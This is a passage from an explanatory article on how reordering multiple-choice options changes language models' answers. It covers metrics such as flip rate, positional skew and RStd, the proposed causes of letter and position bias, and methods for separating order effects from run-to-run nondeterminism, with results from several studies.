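The positional skew is the standard deviation of g across the letters, and with four options it also ranges from 0 to 0.433. Both factors can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

The identity holds for any set of orderings in which every option appears equally often at every position, including the set of all K! orderings, but it fails for other sets. Suppose a researcher runs only the canonical order and its reverse, so that the options at A and D swap places. A perfect model has a flip rate of zero, but if most of the correct answers are at A or D, most of its answers will be at those two letters in both orderings, and the pooled SD will be above zero.

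Ok and colleagues measured the size of this error using eight models that they had run in all 24 orderings. With four random orderings per question, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by 16%, and in the worst case by 67%. Subtracting the uneven share that the stable questions contribute makes the identity exact again and doesn't require an answer key.

### Two models with the same pooled SD

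Two hypothetical models show how much information a pooled SD can leave out. One changes its answer on 60% of the questions when the options are reordered, with only a slight lean towards A, while the other changes its answer on 12% and chooses A for most of those.

| | Flips often, slight lean | Flips rarely, strong lean |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Answers to flipping questions at A / B / C / D | 35 / 25 / 20 / 20% | 78 / 8 / 7 / 7% |
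| Positional skew | 0.061 | 0.306 |
| All answers at A / B / C / D | 31.0 / 25.0 / 22.0 / 22.0% | 31.4 / 23.0 / 22.8 / 22.8% |
| Pooled SD | 0.037 | 0.037 |

For the model that flips often, the departures from 25% are 0.10, 0, −0.05 and −0.05. The mean of their squares is 0.00375, the square root of that is 0.061, and multiplying by 0.60 gives 0.037. For the other model, the same steps give 0.306 × 0.12, which is also 0.037. Someone who saw only the letters each model chose over the whole test could hardly tell the models apart.

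In use, reordering the options could change the first model's answers to three in five questions and the second model's to about one in eight. The flip rate also limits how much accuracy can vary. A question whose answer never changes is either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so the scores for any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate, which is 60 points for the first model and 12 for the second.

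Models differ in both flip rate and skew. Ok and colleagues computed the two factors for 41 open-weight models on up to 12 benchmarks. Differences in flip rate accounted for 41% of the variation in the logarithm of the pooled SD, and differences in skew for 35%. The remaining 24% came from the two tending to rise together. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical knowledge, had nearly the same pooled SD as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a four-option test of logical reasoning, but one had a higher flip rate and the other a greater skew.

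Comparing models by pooled SD can therefore mislead readers about which one has steadier answers. Developers often release a base model along with a post-trained version, which has been trained further to follow instructions. Post-trained versions usually flip less. But in about one in six of the pairs for which Ok and colleagues found clear changes in both statistics, the pooled SD moved in the opposite direction from the flip rate. In some of these pairs, the post-trained model flipped on fewer questions, but its remaining flips leaned so much more towards certain letters that its pooled SD rose.

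### What each pattern says about position

If reordering the options changes few of a model's answers, and those changes mostly go to the same letter, this is evidence that the model relies on position in the usual sense. It tends to default to that letter on questions where its answer isn't steady. The pattern does not show whether the letter itself or its place in the list causes the skew.

Ok and colleagues checked whether the skew reflects such a preference. They used 5% of the questions to estimate each model's letter prior, which is its average preference for each letter regardless of content. They then compared this prior with the flipping answers to the other 95%. On four-option tests, these answers leaned towards the letters that the prior favoured, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they assigned the prior's values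 to the wrong letters, the similarity fell to −0.10. Among models of similar accuracy, those with a more uneven prior also had a larger skew.

Results are harder to interpret when a model's answers flip often but the flips are spread evenly across the letters. This pattern rules out a strong preference for one letter across the whole test, but the order of the options may still decide a large share of the answers. The model may have little reason to choose between two options. Ok and colleagues found that flips are most common where the two leading options have similar probabilities, so that a small influence from the order is enough to change the answer.

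Alternatively, the model may rely heavily on position but favour different letters on different questions. If it always answered A to a quarter of the flipping questions, always B to another quarter, and so on, it would choose each letter equally often and the skew would be zero, even though position determined all of those answers.

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-chat on WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions with two options each, and then swapped the options. The recorded answer changed on 100% of the questions, which means that the model gave the same letter before and after each swap. This rate doesn't determine the skew, which would be 0.5, the highest value possible with two options, if the letter was always A, and zero if it was A for half of the questions and B for the other half.

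Measuring a model's letter preference on each question separately could expose preferences that cancel out in the total, but four orderings are too few for this. If a model always gives the same letter to a question, the four letters' shares of its answers have a standard deviation of 0.433. If it picks letters at random, the standard deviation still averages about 0.20 over four answers, because four random picks rarely land on four different letters. With all 24 orderings, random picks would spread much more evenly, so a real preference would stand out.

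A recent commercial model also shows many answer changes spread evenly across positions. Ok and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 535 MMLU questions in four rotations. Its answers changed on 34% of the questions, but the skew was only 0.011, which gives a pooled SD of 0.004. Judged by the pooled SD alone, the model would look almost unaffected by order. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between calls, not effects of order. Whatever their cause, they all matter to anyone who relies on a single answer from this model, but they hardly affect a benchmark score averaged over hundreds of questions.

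### The same split for accuracy at each letter

RStd and the placement range split in a similar way. Let SC be the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every rotation, and let h(j) be its accuracy on the flipping questions when their correct answer is at letter j. Questions with a stable wrong answer never add to the score, so accuracy with every correct answer at letter j is

A(j) = SC + FL × h(j)

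SC is the same at every letter and drops out of any comparison between letters. This leaves

Balanced RStd = flip rate × standard deviation of h

Placement range = flip rate × (highest h − lowest h)

Since h lies between 0 and 1, the placement range cannot exceed the flip rate. LLaMA-30B had a range of 27 points, so its answers changed on at least 27% of the MMLU questions. But a model can have a small range and still flip on many questions, as Llama-2-70B did.

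The skew and the unevenness of h usually agree, but the skew depends on which letters the model chooses, while h depends on where the correct answer is when the model gets it right. Ok and colleagues give an example with four options in which the model answers A, C, C and A over the four rotations. It chooses the option that was originally first in two of the rotations and the one that was originally second in the other two.

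If the original first option is correct, the model is right when that option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, so the placement range for this question is 100 points. If the original third option is correct, the model is always wrong and the range is zero. The flip rate and the skew are the same in both cases. Over a whole test, these differences mostly average out. Across the models and benchmarks, the two kinds of unevenness had a rank correlation of 0.92. With only two options, g and h are identical.

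### A case where the statistics disagree

Hanna and Feng tested whether methods that make answers less sensitive to order also make them more accurate. They gave four small or mid-sized models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) 1,140 questions, 20 from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Each model answered every question with its options in every rotation. They used two prompts, one requesting only the letter and the other requesting brief reasoning before the final answer.

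They computed RStd over all the rotations, so each question's correct answer appeared once at every letter. To estimate uncertainty, they randomly resampled the questions 10,000 times and recalculated each statistic each time.

The last column of the table divides RStd by the flip rate. By the identity above, this ratio is the standard deviation of h, which measures how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies with the letter of the correct answer.

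| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate | RStd, in points | RStd ÷ flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Letter only | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reasoning | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Letter only | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning | 86.8% | 21.3% | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Letter only | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 0.07 |
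| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 75.3% | 33.8% | 3.59 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Letter only | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Reasoning cut Llama-3.1-8B's RStd by 85%, from 5.56 to 0.81, while its flip rate stayed near 54%. The 95% interval for the change in flip rate runs from a fall of 4.6 points to a rise of 1.6, so the flip rate may not have changed. The interval for the fall in RStd is 3.1 to 5.8 points, well above zero.

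With reasoning, Llama's accuracy stopped depending on which letter held the correct answer, but more than half of its individual answers still changed with the rotation. Reporting both statistics matters here because RStd alone would suggest that reasoning had nearly solved the problem, and the flip rate alone would suggest that it had done nothing.

Some of those changes come from variation between identical calls rather than from order. In a separate check, Llama answered 100 MMLU questions in four identical calls each, and its answer changed on 27 questions with the reasoning prompt and 10 with the letter-only prompt. Reasoning may therefore have made the model less sensitive to order but more variable in general, and the two effects may have cancelled out in the flip rate.

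The result for Llama did not hold for the other models. For GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning lowered both statistics. For Qwen2.5-7B, RStd rose, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 neither statistic changed by more than chance could explain. Very low values of RStd also need careful interpretation, because RStd can't go below zero and random variation always pushes it upwards. Claude's RStd of 0.42 has an interval from 0.23 to 1.31, so the ratios of 0.02 and 0.03 in the table are effectively the same.

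Hanna and Feng also found a case in which the two statistics moved in opposite directions. In their two-stage method, the model first writes a short answer without seeing the options, then matches that answer to the list in a second request. For Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the flip rate by 5.3 points but raised RStd from 5.6 to 8.8, meaning that accuracy depended more on the position of the correct answer. There was no clear change in overall accuracy. The model may default to a particular letter when its written answer matches none of the options well. This comparison is weaker than the one for reasoning because the two-stage requests went through a different hosting route, and Hanna and Feng could not confirm that both routes served an identical model.

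### Three related statistics

Other papers use statistics that overlap with these. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Choice Kullback-Leibler Divergence (CKLD), and *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) proposed the permutation bias metric. The WinoGrande figures above use the two-order fluctuation rate that Wei and colleagues defined.

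| Statistic | What it measures | Orderings | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKLD (Choi and colleagues) | Gap between the letter shares of the correct answers and of the model's answers | One | Yes |
| Permutation bias metric (Guda and colleagues) | Variance of each content's probability across orderings, averaged over the options | All K! | No, but needs probabilities |
| Two-order fluctuation rate (Wei and colleagues) | Share of questions with a different answer after a reversal | Two | No |

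CKLD is the sum over letters of p × log(p/q), where p is the share of questions whose correct answer is that letter and q is the share of the model's answers that are that letter. For LLaMA-30B on the balanced MMLU samples, CKLD is 0.04. Unlike plain letter counts, it allows for an uneven answer key, but it compares only the totals for each letter. On a balanced test, a model that answered B whenever A was correct, C whenever B was correct, D whenever C was correct and A whenever D was correct would get every question wrong and have a CKLD of zero.

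The permutation bias metric also detects sensitivity to order that is too small to change the model's answer. Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The model chooses that option both times, so the flip rate is zero. But the probability is 0.15 above its average of 0.75 in one ordering and 0.15 below it in the other, so the metric is 0.15², or 0.0225.

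A low value does not show ability, however, because a model that gave every option the same probability in every ordering would get a perfect score of zero. Guda and colleagues met this problem when they trained models to reduce the metric, and they had to add a term that penalised spreading probability evenly.

The fluctuation rate needs only two runs per question, but it misses any change that appears only in other orderings. It therefore can't exceed the flip rate over a larger set of orderings that includes the canonical order and its reverse. On MMLU, Wei and colleagues measured fluctuation rates of 29% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for Llama-2-70B-chat when they reversed the answers but kept the letters in place. These are minimum estimates of the share of answers that would change over all 24 orderings, and they don't show which letters the changing answers favour.

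## Why a model's answer changes with the order

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why reordering the options can change a model's answer. The model may be biased toward a certain letter, it may be biased toward a certain place in the list, or it may give two options such similar probabilities that a slight influence changes which one it picks. More than one explanation can apply to the same question. For instance, a slight bias toward the letter A changes the answer only when two options have almost equal probabilities.

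### Telling letters from places

Ordinary reordering moves the answers but leaves A at the top, so it can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. An experimenter can separate the two by moving the letters while the answers stay in place, or by moving whole lines so that each answer keeps its letter. The table shows what two very simple models would choose when each change is made to the radiator question.

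| Version | List, from the top | Model that always picks A | Model that always picks the first line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A heat, B light, C solar, D electrical | heat | heat |
| Ordinary reordering | A electrical, B heat, C light, D solar | electrical | electrical |
| Only the letters move | D heat, A light, B solar, C electrical | light | heat |
| Whole lines move | D electrical, A heat, B light, C solar | heat | electrical |

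Suppose one model always picks A and another always picks the first line. The ordinary reordering changes both models' answers. Moving only the letters changes the answers of the model that always picks A, and moving whole lines, letters included, changes the answers of the model that always picks the first line.

### Shuffling or removing the letters

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences in 2023. They first shuffled the letters, so that a preference for a line would no longer favour a particular letter. If a line preference were the main cause, RStd should have fallen sharply. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on ARC-Challenge, a harder companion to ARC-Easy. Shuffling the letters also lowered the model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

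Zheng and colleagues then removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd fell to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge. They concluded that models are biased mainly toward certain letters, and that bias toward certain positions is weaker and varies by model and task.

Both tests are experiments, so changing the prompt did cause the change in RStd. But removing the letters also changed how the researchers determined each model's answer. GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full, and for the open-weight models the researchers compared the probability of each option's whole text, adjusted for length. Part of the fall in RStd may come from this second change. Shuffling the letters avoids the problem, but the paper's tables include shuffling results only for GPT-3.5-turbo.

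The effect of removing the letters also differed between models, as these MMLU results without solved examples show.

| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without | Accuracy with letters | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.5 | 1.0 | 67.2% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8% | 44.7% |
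| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0% | 58.9% |

RStd fell by an average of 6.4 points across 20 models. LLaMA-30B kept most of its imbalance, and the two larger Llama-2 models became less balanced, here and on ARC-Challenge. Zheng and colleagues suggest that two preferences partly cancelled out in these models. For example, a model that favours the letter A but avoids the first position would look balanced until someone removed the letters.

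When the prompt had no solved examples, removing the letters lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC-Challenge and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option everyday questions. With five examples, removing them raised the average on all three benchmarks, by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points, probably because the examples show the model what an answer without a letter looks like. These gains, including gains for 14 of the 20 models on MMLU, appear in the paper's tables, but its text describes lower accuracy as the usual result, with a few exceptions when the prompt has five examples.

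It is unclear why models prefer certain letters. They may favour letters that are more often correct in the training data, but LLaMA models of different sizes, all trained on the same data, showed no consistent pattern. Solved examples in the prompt can even reverse a preference, as when LLaMA-30B avoided C without examples but favoured it with five.

### Evidence for a preference for places

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) found signs that an option's position matters more than its letter. The study uses 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts. Ovcharov showed models the options without the question and moved the correct answer to each position in turn.

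Suppose a model ignores the content of the options. If every correct answer is moved to A, its accuracy equals the share of questions on which it picks A, and the same holds for B, C and D. The four accuracies then add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly the model favors one letter, so an average above 25% has to come from the content. Llama 3.1 8B, which picked A on 92% of the questions, scored 29.2% in the published order without seeing the questions. Its letter preferences alone would have given 28.7%, which is above 25% because the answer key contains more As than any other letter.

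Ovcharov also found that models avoided the first option, and that this avoidance was essentially unchanged when Cyrillic letters or digits replaced the Latin letters. The Latin letter A was therefore not the cause.

Zheng and colleagues had made a similar change and drawn the opposite conclusion. GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd on MMLU was 5.5 with the usual letters, 6.8 with lower-case letters, 3.8 with digits and 8.1 with capitals in brackets. They took the lack of a marked improvement as support for a letter preference. Neither result settles the question, because the new labels keep the old order. The digit 1 is still both the first label and the label on the first line, so a model could be avoiding the first label of any familiar series.

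A cleaner test moves the labels and lines separately, as in the table for the radiator question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) reports both versions for a model trained further to give the same answer in every ordering. On JudgeBench, which tests models as judges of other models' responses, the place of a line affected this model's answers far more than its label did. The answers were 79.0% consistent when only the labels moved and 45.5% consistent when the lines moved with their labels.

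On PreferenceBench, another test of models as judges, the two figures were much closer, at 62.8% and 66.9%. Consistency was highest, at 87.2%, under ordinary reordering, probably because the extra training used that kind of reordering. All these figures were measured after that training, and the balance between the effects of letter and place may differ in a model without it.

### Nonsense questions and copied patterns

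In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) tested models on meaningless questions. Their NonsenseQA dataset has 1,000 questions with four options each, all made of random words, and they marked one option per question as correct at random. Nothing in a question indicates the correct option, so accuracy should be about 25%.

In one experiment, 13 open-weight models received five solved examples, with the correct answers in both the examples and the test questions moved to the same letter. With ordinary letters, several models had a median score above 95% across these placements, and no model averaged below 40%. Some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, referred to the earlier answers in their reasoning, while others, such as Qwen3-8B, followed the pattern without mentioning it.

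When Nowak and colleagues replaced every letter with a dash and asked for the answer in full, several models' accuracy fell to nearly 25%, but some stayed near 50%. The labels were now identical and the words meaningless, so the models that stayed near 50% were most likely using the position of the correct answers in the examples. Models can therefore pick up a pattern of positions without any letters. The drop in accuracy does not measure the effect of the letters alone, because this test, like Zheng's, also changed how the model's answer was read.

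This kind of copying could make a model more sensitive to position when some letters are correct more often than others in a test's solved examples. But order effects are often large even in prompts without examples, where copying can't explain them.

### When two options are close

In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured that order matters when a model is unsure which of its two or three leading options is right, and that a preference for certain positions then decides between them. The favoured position depends on the question. In one of their examples, the question is what most shop goods are even during a sale, and the options include "overpriced" and "expensive". GPT-4 and InstructGPT both changed their answers when the order of the options changed.

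They could not see the models' probabilities, so most of their evidence for uncertainty is indirect and weaker than it looks:

- The gap between the best- and worst-ordering scores was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors. A model that is nearly always right has few answers that can change, so some correlation would appear whatever the cause.
- More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 was sensitive to order also affected InstructGPT. But order could decide InstructGPT's result on 43% to 74% of the questions in each benchmark, so two unrelated lists could overlap about as much.
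- When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions. This means little without the same figure for questions whose answers did not change.

In a more direct test, the researchers had each model rank the options, then moved only its top two. On CommonsenseQA, putting these two in the most and least favourable positions reproduced 63% of GPT-4's gap between its best and worst orderings, and 72% of InstructGPT's. When they instead fixed the top two in neighbouring positions and reordered the rest, only 23% and 38% of the gap remained. The positions of the top two options therefore had a large effect on the answer. The percentages may be somewhat high, because the researchers found the most effective positions using questions from the same benchmarks.

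A preference for one letter can change a model's answer when the model is uncertain about the content. Zheng and colleagues assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for the letter times its preference for the content. Suppose a model prefers A to B by 1.5 to 1, and content X to content Y by 1.2 to 1. If X is at A, the odds for X are 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8 to 1, so the model picks X. If X is at B, the odds are 1.2 / 1.5, or 0.8 to 1, so it picks Y. If the model preferred X by 3 to 1, the odds would be 4.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, and it would pick X in both orders.

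A strong enough preference for a letter can also change the model's answer when one option is well ahead on content. On the radiator question, the model clearly preferred "heat" to the other options, but its preference for the letter A was even stronger.

### Testing the conjecture with probabilities

Ok and colleagues tested the conjecture on open-weight models, whose probabilities they could read. For each question in its canonical order, they measured the gap in probability between the two most probable letters. They then used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well this gap separated flipping questions from stable ones. AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen flipping question has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one. At 0.5 the gap does no better than chance, and at 1 it separates the two groups perfectly. The median AUC across all pairs of model and benchmark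 was 0.85.

The test is partly circular, because the gap is measured from the canonical answer, which also helps decide whether a question counts as flipping. On benchmarks with at least three options, leaving that answer out when deciding which questions flipped lowered the median AUC from 0.87 to 0.82. Difficulty could also explain the link between small gaps and flipping, since hard questions tend to show both. But the AUC was still 0.76 among questions that the model got wrong in every ordering, which all have the same accuracy.

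The gap was much less informative when the model's canonical answer was wrong. With that answer left out of the count, the AUC was 0.84 for questions the model first got right and 0.63 for those it first got wrong. So a model can be confidently wrong in one ordering and change its answer in another. These results are all correlations, and Ok and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty causes the flips.

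Answers that change with the order also tend towards the letters that the model's letter prior favours. Ok and colleagues divided the letter probabilities by this prior, which lowered the positional skew by about 36% on average but the flip rate by only 2%. When they shuffled the prior's values among the letters before dividing, the skew rose by 34%.

A model's average preference for certain letters affects which letter it picks when reordering changes its answer. But removing that preference prevents few of the changes, which suggests that a single fixed preference doesn't cause most of them. The remaining changes may come from preferences that differ from question to question, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka supposed, or from errors in estimating the average preference. Ok and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

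### Making the same questions harder

In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) varied uncertainty directly by asking 7,609 Italian reading questions with and without the passage that contains the answer. Each question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The table shows accuracy when the correct answer was listed first and when it was listed second.

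| Model | With passage: first / second | Without passage: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% / 84.6% | 66.2% / 28.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0% / 90.9% | 76.5% / 61.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 91.8% / 90.7% | 69.5% / 66.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0% / 91.3% | 69.3% / 76.2% |
| Phi-4-14B | 92.3% / 91.2% | 63.7% / 76.1% |

Removing the passage widened the difference between the two positions for all five models, and in Gemini 2 and Phi-4 it also reversed which position was favoured. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the questions and answers stayed the same. But the prompts also became shorter and included a new instruction to pick the more plausible answer even if neither seemed correct.

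Llama's result is the least reliable of the five. Without the passage, it gave 507 invalid replies when the correct answer came first and 2,026 when it came second, which may account for part of the gap in accuracy between the two orders. Gemini 1.5 gave few invalid replies, but its gap still grew from 2 points to 15.

The position a model favoured also depended on the task. When Llama-3.1-8B chose the better of two long answers, it was right 83.7% of the time when the better answer came first and 37.2% when it came second. When it chose the more persuasive of two Reddit comments, it was right 41.1% of the time when that comment came first and 75.8% when it came second. All five models did better on the Reddit comments when the more persuasive one came second.

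A fixed preference for a letter or position could not produce this reversal. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned from online debates that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one, but they did not test this. Zheng and colleagues had found moderately similar preferences across subjects, but they tested only ordinary exam-style questions.

### What happens inside the model

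A letter preference could affect a model's answer when symbol binding fails. Symbol binding is the step that connects the option the model judges best with its letter. If this step fails, the model may favour the right content but still output a letter it prefers. In an example from Nowak and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B reached the wrong conclusion on a science question with lettered options. When dashes replaced the letters and the model answered with the option's full text, it reached the right conclusion, which matched its reasoning. Removing the letters also removes the binding step, so Zheng's results fit this explanation, but they don't show where in the network binding fails.

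An option's position can affect the answer earlier, while the model is processing the list. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, a restriction called causal attention. The model therefore processes the first option without access to the others, but can draw on all of them when it reaches the last. Reordering changes which options can influence how the model processes the others, although the final "Answer:" can draw on the whole list whatever the order.

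Models also use position encoding, which marks each token's place in the prompt, so the same text can produce different internal values on the first line and the fourth. Researchers have built models whose answers don't depend on option order by removing the differences between options in both attention and position encoding. These two mechanisms explain how order can affect the answer, but not why one model favours A and another favours D.

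Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, found that accuracy was more than 14 percentage points higher when a reading passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. They traced the difference to causal attention, which prevents the model from using a later passage when it processes the options. It also prevents the model from using later options when it processes earlier ones, but the experiment moved only the passage, so its results can't be used to estimate how many answers change for this reason when the options are reordered.

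## Separating order effects from random variation and question content

A model may answer two orderings of a question differently for reasons other than the order itself. Commercial models' answers vary between identical calls, and moving the options can change what a question means, so a new answer may be correct. The flip rate includes these changes along with those caused by order, so researchers need further measurements to separate them.

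### Why identical prompts get different answers

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every possible token a score y, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(y/T), where T is the temperature. If the letter A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, A is about 2.7 times as probable as B at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as probable at 0.1. At 0, the software picks the token with the highest score. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) explains that, in theory, the same prompt should then always produce the same output.

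Hosted models still vary at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to the changing load on the servers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server splits up the sums, which changes the order of the additions. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

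These numerical differences are tiny, so they can change the model's answer only when two letters have almost the same score. Reordering also changes answers most often on these close questions, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart. Answers can vary more when the model writes out its reasoning, since one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. The variation is easy to detect in multiple-choice tests because each answer is a single letter (*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, 2025).

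### Repeating a prompt instead of reordering it

Ok and colleagues measured this variation in three commercial OpenAI models. They asked for one-letter answers to 535 MMLU questions in all four rotations of the answer options, then sent the canonical order a second time. Repeat disagreement is the share of questions that a model answers differently in the two identical calls. Reorder disagreement compares the canonical order with each of the other three rotations and averages the results. Both measures compare two calls at a time, so neither has more chances to detect a change.

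| Model | Repeat disagreement | Reorder disagreement | Flip rate over four rotations | Flip rate expected from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% | 30.8% |

GPT-6 Luna changed its answers more often after reordering than after repetition, by 4.2 percentage points, or about 22 questions. It is the only model for which chance can't easily explain the increase. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers differed between repeats on only 9 questions, so the test is too small to rule out a slight effect of order.

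The last column of the table comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a model has a usual answer to every question, and each call strays from it independently with probability e. Two calls agree when neither strays, so they disagree with probability 1 − (1 − e)². This ignores the rare case in which both stray to the same answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol, a disagreement of 1.7% implies that e is about 0.0085. Over four calls, the chance of at least one change is

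1 − (1 − 0.0085)⁴ ≈ 0.034

A model insensitive to order would therefore have a flip rate of about 3.4%, or 18 questions. GPT-6.1 Sol flipped on 19, or 3.6%. Comparing that rate directly with its repeat disagreement of 1.7% would wrongly suggest that reordering had doubled the number of changes.

The calculation assumes that every question is equally likely to produce a stray answer, which is unrealistic. If the model were instead evenly split between two answers on 3.4% of the questions and always gave the same answer to the rest, two calls would still disagree on 1.7% of all questions. Four calls would produce both answers on seven in eight of the split questions, giving a flip rate of 3.0%. The same assumption lowers the expected figure for GPT-6 Luna from 30.8% to 29.4%.

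The repeated calls may also not be independent, because those sent close together may run under similar server conditions and agree more often than calls sent hours apart. The repeats covered only the canonical order, and a model's answers may vary more in another order. Ok and colleagues therefore don't estimate how much of each flip rate comes from reordering.

They assume that their open-weight models give the same answer when a prompt is repeated, but Thinking Machines reports that common open-source software can give varying results even on a user's own hardware. A few repeated runs would test this assumption.

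Hanna and Feng ran the repeat check on their other three models as well as Llama. They sent each of 100 MMLU questions four times at temperature 0, the same number of calls they used to calculate their flip rates.

| Model | Prompt | Changed over four identical calls | Changed over four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Letter only | 0% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Reasoning | 4% | 13.1% |
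| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Letter only | 3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning | 12% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Letter only | 1% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 21% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Letter only | 10% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 27% | 53.3% |

With the letter-only prompt, repetition changed few answers, so random variation can't explain most of the flips. With reasoning, repetition changed 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, while rotation changed about a third. The 21% figure comes from only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the share of flips due to random variation is uncertain. Llama's scores also varied between identical runs with reasoning. In four runs, it answered 70, 71, 65 and 69 of the 100 questions correctly.

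### An audit of 18 multimodal models

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that accept text and images. They changed the order of answer options, evidence passages, search results, images, and mixtures of text and images, using six orderings per question. Flip rates for answer options ranged from 9% for ChatGPT 5.5 to 79% for Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B and averaged 36%. Gemini-Pro 3.1 had the lowest average over all five kinds of reordering, at 13.4%.

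These figures include random variation. To estimate it, Paruchuri and colleagues sent each question six times in its original order and subtracted the resulting flip rate from the one for six different orderings. They tested Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 at temperature 0. On MMLU-Pro's answer options, between 51% and 75% of the flip rate remained after the subtraction, so a quarter to a half of the apparent order effect would have appeared without any reordering.

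The share varied with the material. When the researchers reordered medical images, Gemini-Pro's flip rate rose from 3% for identical prompts to 10%, and Gemini-Flash's from 10% to 14%. When they reordered passages of medical evidence, Gemini-Pro's rate rose from 11% to 20%, and Gemini-Flash's from 15% to 21%.

Subtracting the rate of random changes from the total rate of changed answers can understate the effect of order. Suppose order would change the answers to 10% of questions, and random variation independently changes 5%. Some questions fall into both groups, so the total is 14.5%, and subtracting 5% leaves 9.5%. If random variation changes half of all answers, the same subtraction leaves only 5%. Paruchuri and colleagues found that the estimated excess shrank at temperatures of 0.7 and above, where random variation hid much of the effect of order. They used temperature 0 wherever the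 provider allowed it, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the audit didn't support that setting.

As a further check, they sent each ordering to the six commercial models three times and took the majority answer. This changed the flip rates by at most 4 points, which suggests that random variation doesn't account for most flips. The check is weak for close questions, though, because if a model is evenly split between two answers, the majority of three calls is as random as a single call.

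The audit also includes a statistical model that separates what its authors call ordering noise from systematic bias:

logit(p) = α(θ − β − δ − γ)

In the version used for this comparison, p is the probability that a model gives its own most frequent answer to a question, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The model's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is β, and α measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. Each time a new ordering is drawn, whether first, second or later, δ is the shift shared by all questions in a dataset, and γ is the shift for one question in that ordering. The spread of γ is the ordering noise, estimated at 0.088 for answer options. The average size of δ is the systematic bias, estimated at 0.003.

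Both numbers have misleading names. γ is fixed for each ordering, so ordering noise does not include variation between identical calls. All 18 models share the same γ, so effects that differ from model to model largely cancel out. When α is 1, a shift of 0.088 changes a 50% probability by only about two percentage points.

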